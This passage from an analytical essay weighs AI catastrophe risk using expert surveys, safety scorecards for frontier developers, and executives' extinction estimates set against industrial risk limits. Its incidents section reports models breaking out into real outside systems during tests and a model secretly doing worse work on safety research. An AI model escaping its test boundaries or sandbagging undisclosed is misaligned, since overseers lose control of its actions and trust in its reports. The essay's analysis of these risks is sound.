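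Anthropic has learned more since 2023. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence fits badly with the optimistic scenario, in which the techniques of 2023 were already largely sufficient, though it does not prove that alignment is impossible. Amodei, by contrast, said in July 2025 that he saw no evidence at all that the company would be unable to control the technology. Later that year, critics looked for a published account of what would convince Anthropic that it was in a pessimistic scenario and could not find one.

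The company has since raised the alarm to some degree, and its chief executive has publicly agreed with most of what Coxon said. But it has not called for the halt it once suggested for the near-pessimistic scenario. Its leaders may consider the intermediate scenario more likely, or they may think a halt is unachievable. Supporters should want to know which reason it is.

### How far informed people differ

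No major survey seems to have asked people how likely each of these scenarios is. Surveys usually ask for the overall chance of a catastrophe, and the answers differ enormously.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, one of the most careful recent forecasts, surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate was 10%. The higher figure is more relevant here because an argument about superintelligence assumes that AI will become extremely capable. That figure excludes futures in which people survive but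 permanently lose control.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher numbers.

The same paper reports the answers to a similar question from people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Attendees were presumably more worried than most people, the wording was a little different, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. The Harvard figure is very weak evidence of expert opinion, but it is a useful reminder that polls of self-selected groups can mislead.

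People who work on these risks professionally are also a self-selected group, and they disagree widely. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some respondents did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, so part of the disagreement was about what the question meant.

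Most AI researchers seem to worry more about other problems than about existential risk or alignment. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% concerned existential risk and 4.0% concerned alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. Karanam sees this as a corrective to headlines about extinction. The results do count against the idea that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but they are weak evidence of how likely researchers think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still worry most about a fraud they expect next year.

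Unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference. In another survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. They might worry more if they knew more, or they might have read little about the danger because it seemed far-fetched.

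The definition of a catastrophe also makes a large difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over the next five years if things continued as usual. But the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far less than extinction.

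Even allowing for that, the numbers look too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than one in four, even though that threshold is easier to reach. The risks are not independent, and a single disaster could count under several headings. Still, people who estimate many dangers one at a time often end up with an implausibly large total, and that may have happened here.

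The odds of a halt are at least as uncertain, and fewer people have tried to estimate them. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release is a much smaller step than halting development. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to take protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who expects them to can think that alignment is very hard and still be fairly hopeful.

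A halt is plausible enough to include in the model, since some people who know the subject support slowing down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, supported that second survey. Neither survey included a question about whether supporting Anthropic makes a halt more or less likely.

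### How much of the quarrel the odds explain

In one LessWrong exchange, someone who worked for a competitor wrote that they were happy Anthropic existed and that many criticisms of AI companies were unrealistic. A critic of Anthropic replied that their real disagreement was probably about the chance of catastrophe. The critic wrote that pragmatic compromises make sense when the risk is fairly low but are unacceptable when it is high, and that they had often seen arguments about AI companies come down to this disagreement about risk.

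A person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 90% will disagree about almost everything a frontier developer does. But differences in their risk estimates explain much less of the disagreement among people who are already worried. Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite his double-digit estimate, while others with similar estimates would not work there, and Coxon left while Hubinger stayed.

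Two people can give the same estimate of the chance of catastrophe and disagree about whether to support the safer developer. Suppose Anna is sure that alignment is of middling difficulty. In the model, her chance of catastrophe without a halt is 40%, and supporting the safer developer is worth +1.7 points. Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy and a 40% chance that it is very hard. His chance of catastrophe is also about 40%, but for him the net value of support is −0.1 points. They differ because Anna thinks a developer's care could decide the outcome, while Ben thinks almost any developer would succeed if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is very hard. A survey question about the chance of catastrophe alone would not reveal this difference.

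They might also disagree about politics, or about whether Anna's calculation is the right way to decide. Pace could accept every number in it and still say that no company may take such a risk with other people's lives.

It would be more useful to ask each side separately how much a careful developer lowers the risk and how supporting it affects the chance of a halt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a promising format, in which 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century worked together to find out why. Nobody seems to have tried this with Anthropic's employees and the people who refuse to work there.

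## How much safer the best-rated developer is than the others

The model's middling case uses an invented 20-point gap in risk between the two developers. If the true gap is 3 points, raising the safer developer's chance of leading by 10 points cuts the risk by only 0.3 points. A one-point fall in the chance of a halt would cancel that benefit.

The nearest substitutes for a measurement of the real gap are two scorecards, and Anthropic came first in both.

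### The AI Safety Index

The better-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth in a series that began in 2024. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. The panel included Stuart Russell; David Krueger; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They grouped the indicators into six domains:

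- risk assessment, meaning how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders test them too
- current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies describe how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks
- existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models used inside the company, and safety research
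- governance and accountability, mostly a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- information sharing, including what a company publishes, which voluntary codes it signs and how it lobbies

Each expert gave letter grades in the domains closest to their field, judging companies against a fixed scale, not against each other. Experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed or whether a small difference between two companies is meaningful.

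The table shows the results alongside those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | D |
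| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | F |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | F |

The institute lists OpenAI's latest grade as a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because every other company's score is at least the minimum for its grade, and OpenAI's is below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If so, a drop of 0.03 points since December lowered OpenAI's grade, which is a good reason to compare the scores rather than the letters.

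The Future of Life Institute also reports that no company exceeds a C−. This applies only to existential safety, since three companies scored higher overall. The best existential safety grade in the scorecard is even lower, a D+.

Existential safety matters most to anyone worried about extinction, and Anthropic has almost no lead there. It must have scored slightly higher than OpenAI, because the institute puts it first in every domain except risk assessment, but the difference was too small to change the letter grade. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy, but placed them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The pattern was the same in December, when the top three all got a D and the other five an F. Tegmark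 told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers had found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes mostly from governance, where it got a B against OpenAI's C, and information sharing, where it got a B+ against a B−. If the letters are converted back into numbers, these two domains account for about three fifths of the lead. Good governance and openness may well make a catastrophe less likely, since people who can safely report a problem are more likely to report it. But any such effect is indirect, and nobody knows how large it is.

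### Movement since 2024

The first grades were lower. According to United Nations University, Anthropic got a C in December 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, xAI a D−, and Meta an F. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since July 2025, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved during 2025 and then levelled off. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points to 0.36 and is now 0.38.

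For the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the average lead of the top three over the other four fell slightly, from 1.35 points to 1.25. This does not support the institute's announcement in its December press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), that the top performers were pulling away from the rest. The lead did widen in 2026, to 1.49, mostly because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek dropped.

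Some of this movement probably has little to do with safety. The institute changed some of the indicators between editions, and the panel went from six experts to eight and then seven. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved in the next seven, and its practices are unlikely to have changed that much. Answering the survey may also raise a developer's score. Meta did not answer in December but did in 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in December but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers also had better reasons for marking xAI down, including reports that people had used its Grok model to mass-produce sexual images of children.

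In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework with a version that no longer committed it to pause on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* attributes this change mainly to the company's fear of falling behind. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board, yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from a C+ in December to a B− in July. The reviewers rewarded the new document's detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, which are real merits, even though the policy had become less binding.

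### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025 a team at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, published a narrower and more exact comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The team scored the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul, and ignored everything else the companies had written.

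The assessment uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gives some more weight than others. For example, one criterion might be that the company states how much risk it will accept, and another that it has an outside audit. A company's framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight.

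In the revised results, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
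| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's one-point lead is too small to mean much. The scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and raising OpenAI's score from 50% to 75% on three criteria of average weight would put it ahead. The lead also depends on the governance criteria, without which OpenAI would be ahead by 33% to 29%.

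Both companies fall far short of what the researchers would expect of a nuclear operator. A company could reach 54% by copying the best provision any of the twelve had already written on each point, so much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. The remaining 46 points would need commitments that no company has made. None of the twelve gives a number for the largest risk it is willing to impose on society or describes a systematic way to look for unforeseen kinds of danger. Some have added clauses that make their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

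A score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic is doing a third of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe, because the researchers meant the criteria as an aspiration and AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. The score is for Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced.

Google DeepMind's poor result is a reason for caution about such rankings. It finished just behind Meta in this one but well ahead of it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind used wording that left it more discretion. The index also counts research and testing, where Google DeepMind is stronger. G42's third place may be another reason for caution, since G42 is not a frontier developer. Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers suggest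 that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

### Documents and danger

The researchers who scored the frameworks could not tell whether companies follow them, and did not judge whether the promised procedures are any good. xAI, for example, promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Anthropic earned 75% for outside review because it commits to a compliance check about once a year. But Anthropic says the check covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass every year while its models became more dangerous.

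The AI Safety Index covers more than promises, but it has a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute says that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft. It also acknowledges that the index may undervalue safety culture, one of the main things people mean when they call Anthropic careful. Coxon's comparison of the cultures at Anthropic and OpenAI may be more informative than a scorecard, though it is only one person's view.

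Rankings of openness can also disagree. Anthropic leads the index in information sharing. But when Stanford CRFM asked companies to report on their own transparency for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Anthropic was one of six whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

Chinese companies are especially hard to compare with the others. Companies earn higher grades for voluntary policies and public disclosure, which are less common in China, where companies tend to wait for official rules. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese law to allow for this. It also told them that no binding national rule there explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so the low grades reflect more than a cultural misunderstanding. Still, the grades are weak evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek would handle superintelligence worse than an American company, a comparison central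 to many arguments for staying in the race.

The current harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes, because outside researchers run the same benchmarks on every company's models. Anthropic has the highest grade, a B−, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a C. This is modest evidence that Anthropic's models behave better in ordinary use. The lead is not very stable, since OpenAI had the higher grade in July 2025, when the institute used a partly different set of tests. Reviewers also described passing these benchmarks as basic functionality, and a model that refuses to help with a crime may still be impossible to control if it were much more capable.

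The grades don't measure the chance of catastrophe. The institute's summary of its reviewers' comments includes the complaint that companies advertise their products as safer than others when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. A C+ and an F might correspond to risks of 10% and 40%, or of 30% and 31%. Stelling and colleagues say only that closing the gap between typical and leading practice could substantially improve safety if better frameworks reduce risk. It is plausible that they do, partly because companies covered by California's law can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, but nobody has tested it.

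The Future of Life Institute is also an interested party. It campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed its call for a ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute chose the indicators, the evidence and the experts, though the experts set the grades. Its campaign gives it an obvious motive to find every company inadequate, so the low absolute grades deserve more suspicion than the ranking. It has much less reason to favour Anthropic, although it gives credit for supporting the kind of regulation it wants, which helps Anthropic more than OpenAI.

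### Incidents

In the months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI also reported in November that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The scorecards mostly lack this kind of evidence of how models behave, so readers may be tempted to use it to correct the ranking.

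The public record of incidents doesn't work well for comparing developers, because most incidents are known only because the companies looked for them and disclosed them. Suppose that one company's models break out of their tests ten times in a year, and the company notices and publishes eight cases. A rival's models break out thirty times, but the rival notices only ten cases and publishes two. The public record makes the first company look four times as bad, although its models misbehaved a third as often. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. A company that runs more tests or has more capable models will also have more to report.

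OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing fits with its own use of a model. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before staff use a model widely. Companies that said nothing received no such advice, though they may do the same or worse. If customers and legislators ranked developers by the incidents they admit, a developer could improve its rank by looking less hard for incidents.

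Courts and journalists uncover some harms whether or not a company is open about them, so that part of the record is a little easier to compare. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and a jury finding on child safety cost Meta $375 million. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude there. But a company with more users will face more lawsuits, and the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, even though several other companies seek defence contracts.

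Incidents are more useful for an absolute judgment than for a relative one. One admitted break-in refutes a claim that a company has its models under control, and the best-rated developer is among those with an admitted break-in. Ranking the companies requires the rate of incidents at each.

### How large a gap the evidence supports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the other companies in the index on testing, disclosure and written policy. This gap has appeared in every edition since July 2025, even though reviewers were free to weigh the evidence differently. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is small and mostly concerns governance and openness. There is even less evidence that the two differ in their preparation for superintelligence, since both got a D+ and the reviewers thought neither had a strategy.

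Most of the measured gap is therefore in written policies, whistleblower protections and safety research. The gap in outcomes could be larger than the gap in scores. If alignment is moderately hard, success might depend on a few decisions in a crisis, and a company with a better culture might make them well for reasons no scorecard can measure. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is some evidence of that. But the gap in outcomes could also be close to zero if every company uses much the same methods and those methods fail.

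A supporter of Anthropic can reasonably believe in a gap of 20 percentage points, but that belief must rest on personal judgement of the company and its people, because these grades cannot show whether the gap is 20 points or 3. The grades are stronger evidence for a large gap if the company that would lead in Anthropic's place is xAI, which scored two whole points lower on the grading scale. At present, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more likely to take that place, and their scores are the closest to Anthropic's.

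## Company leaders' catastrophe estimates compared with accepted limits on risk

Scorecards grade what companies publish and do, but don't estimate the chance that a company's work ends in catastrophe. Several people who run or work for these companies have estimated that chance. Regulators in other industries have set limits on the risk that a chemical plant, a reactor or an airliner may impose, and an absolute standard for AI needs a similar limit.

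### What company leaders have said

Journalists often call these estimates p(doom), meaning someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or people losing control of society. The estimates also cover different periods, and many have no stated period.

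Elon Musk has given several estimates. He told Senator Ted Cruz that humanity's annihilation was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. Cruz repeated the figure on television the day after Coxon resigned. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated the original interview to January, but The Singju Post dates it to 17 March 2025, so the figure was 18 months old when Cruz repeated it. Musk had given the same range at a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, but for the chance that AI "goes bad". In other remarks from 2025, transcribed on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page, he put the chance of an "awesome" future at 80% or 90% and the chance of something like the film *Terminator* at about 10%. When The Economist asked him in July 2026 whether his 10–20% still held,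 he did not deny it, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026).

Amodei's best-known estimate is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reported it alongside other people's odds of extinction. Scribner gives Amodei's range as 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, called that range "slightly higher" than Musk's, but the two men may not have been estimating the same thing.

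In July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later, Shontell asked him about a 10% chance of extinction. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reported that he considered a risk of that size by the end of the decade unacceptable.

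| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Stanciuc |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2025 | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Humanity annihilated | Five to ten years | The Spectator |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | "10 to 20 percent" | AI "goes bad" | None given | The Spectator |
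| Elon Musk | 2025 | "10%" | "like Terminator" | None given | PolitiQuote |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported August 2026 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Royle |
| Dario Amodei | Reported September 2026 | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | Scribner |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | TMZ |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | None given | Royle |
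| Geoffrey Hinton, no longer at a developer | Reported August 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Royle |

Only the estimates by Hubinger, Musk (in March 2025) and Hinton specify a number, a period and an event that would kill everyone, so only these can properly be compared with a limit on deaths per year.

These people are not a representative sample of opinion. Scribner also quotes Yann LeCun, founder of the AI company AMI Labs, who thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts its probability at 99.99%.

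### Limits in other industries

| Activity | Event | Limit or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous industry, UK | Death of a given member of the public | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Hazardous site, UK | One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Nuclear reactor, US | Serious damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year of operation |
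| Nuclear reactor, US | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per year of operation (proposed guideline) |
| Airliner, US | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour |

The British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended to other industries an approach that HSE had developed for nuclear power. Between the two limits on individual risk, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Above the upper limit, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the operator must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public.

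Companies sometimes exceed these limits. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion for accidents that harm 50 or more people.

The American reactor figures are less strict than they look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, meant its safety goals to guide its rules in general, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. It also found that the proposed guideline for a large release was more conservative than its existing public health goals. The core damage figure was proposed by an advisory committee in 1987 (NRC 1997). But core damage need not kill anyone. When the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

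*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the aviation figure as an example of a risk threshold. The figure applies to each type of failure, and an airliner can fail in many ways, so its total risk can be higher than the figure.

### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold, which is a limit on risk itself, from a capability threshold, which is an ability that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. A risk threshold might, for example, cap how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They advise companies to choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.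 They would prefer that regulators eventually set the risk threshold, since a company has little authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

This advice is sensible for managing a model that might help criminals, but it is less useful for loss of control, because someone still has to choose the number and capability tests may be weak evidence of how a model will behave.

A year later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still thought it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The European Union's code of practice for AI leaves the choice to the companies. Under a measure reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how these guide their decisions. This is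 roughly like letting an aircraft manufacturer decide how often its wings may fail, though a manufacturer that had to publish its answer would have some reason to avoid a bad one. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored gives a number for the largest acceptable risk.

Altman has come closest to naming a limit. He told Fortune that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies must not let profit or ego get in the way, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026). He was talking about responsibility and probably did not mean to set a limit, but he evidently considers a 6% chance of extinction by the end of the decade too high. He did not say whether 1% would be acceptable.

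A much stricter limit is attributed to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists had wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to an account the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The story may be partly legend, since Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, denied that anyone had ever treated the danger as a matter of odds. If it is true, Compton's limit was more than 30,000 times lower than a 10% risk.

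### Working the comparison

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05% a year, if humanity's chance of surviving is the same each year. That yearly chance of survival is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%. Since extinction would kill everyone, 1.05% is also each person's yearly chance of being killed by AI, so it can be compared with HSE's limits on individual risk.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in 1,000,000 |
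|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years (Hubinger's minimum, Musk's lowest) | 1.05% | 105 times | 10,500 times |
| 20% in five years (Musk's highest) | 4.4% | 440 times | 44,000 times |
| 10% in thirty years (Hinton's lowest) | 0.35% | 35 times | 3,500 times |
| 20% in thirty years (Hinton's highest) | 0.74% | 74 times | 7,400 times |

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If Hubinger is right, AI more than doubles the average person's chance of dying in a given year. The risk over ten years would have to be below 0.1% to come within the upper British limit, which is 0.01% a year. Even the 6% that Altman mentioned comes to about 1.4% a year if the decade ends with 2030, roughly 140 times the annual limit.

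The calculation spreads the danger evenly over time, which is probably wrong. Most people who fear superintelligence think today's models are fairly safe and that the danger will come from much more capable ones. If the whole 10% fell in a single year, that year's risk would be 1,000 times the limit.

Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly cannot go in the table. He gave no time period, and the annual risk is 2.8% if he meant the next ten years but only 0.3% if he meant the next hundred. The bigger problem is that HSE's limits are about deaths, and things could go really badly without most people dying, for example if a dictator used AI to stay in power permanently. If Amodei did mean that everyone would die, the missing period would hardly matter, because even a 25% risk spread over a thousand years is nearly three times HSE's upper annual limit.

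The aviation figure also needs careful interpretation, because it applies only to hours spent flying. A passenger who flew continuously for ten years, or about 88,000 hours, would have roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of experiencing a given type of catastrophic failure at the permitted rate. A 10% risk is more than a thousand times higher.

HSE's criterion for large accidents is unworkable at this scale. Its limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years averages one death a century. Keeping that average for an accident that kills 8 billion people would mean allowing one every 800 billion years, far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody could demonstrate that any activity is that safe. The limits on individual risk are more useful here, although using them means treating the end of humanity as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

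The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert was less alarmed than the company leaders, putting the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast. If such a catastrophe killed just a tenth of people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 37,000 in the slower case and 1 in 7,000 in the faster one. The first is within the upper British limit and the second is somewhat over it. Both are far above 1 in a million, and both would be up to ten times higher if the catastrophe killed everyone. So the claim that AI exceeds other industries' limits a hundredfold depends on accepting the company leaders' estimates.

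### A guess is not a failure rate

Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability, including himself, is "really just making a wild guess". Ibrahim also considers anything more exact than "not zero" a guess. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident without watching a reactor for 10,000 years. They test its pumps and valves, count how often each one fails and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. Nobody can do this for a superintelligence, because nobody has a list of its parts or their failure rates. Participants in an AI Action Summit discussion stressed how hard it would be to set limits like those for nuclear power and aviation, according to a summary on the OECD's website that is also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

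Some critics also doubt the motives behind these estimates. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get incredibly rich. Talk of doom does make a product sound powerful, which is a reason to discount what chief executives say. That reason applies less to Hubinger, because he admitted in the same reply that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to help sell its product.

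The comparison would still matter if the estimates were badly wrong. If Hubinger's number is ten times too high, the risk is still about ten times the upper British limit. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that he is right, and no danger otherwise, should put the risk at 1% over the decade, which is also about ten times the limit. To get below the limit, they would have to be about 99% sure that he is wrong.

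This reasoning can give too much weight to baseless estimates. A crank who claims that a new telephone mast has a 50% chance of killing everyone should not stop its construction, and most people are rightly more than 99.99% sure that the crank is wrong. It is harder to be that sure about the person who leads alignment science at a frontier developer, especially when Hinton and Musk give similar numbers. But the three have probably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their estimates independently.

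The lack of a measured failure rate also doesn't help a developer meet an absolute standard. An aircraft manufacturer would not get a certificate if it said nobody could estimate how often its wings would fail. The numbers don't establish that AI is exactly 105 times too dangerous, but they justify shifting the burden of proof to the people who want to build it.

### What the benefits could justify

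People accept more risk when they get more in return, and Koessler and colleagues allow that benefits may justify a looser limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the benefits partly through personal experience. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

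Existing limits already make some allowance for benefits. HSE's figure of 1 in 10,000 is for risks imposed on the public in the wider interest of society, such as those from producing electricity and chemicals. But curing most diseases would be worth far more than another chemical plant, so the limit for AI could reasonably be looser, though it is hard to know by how much.

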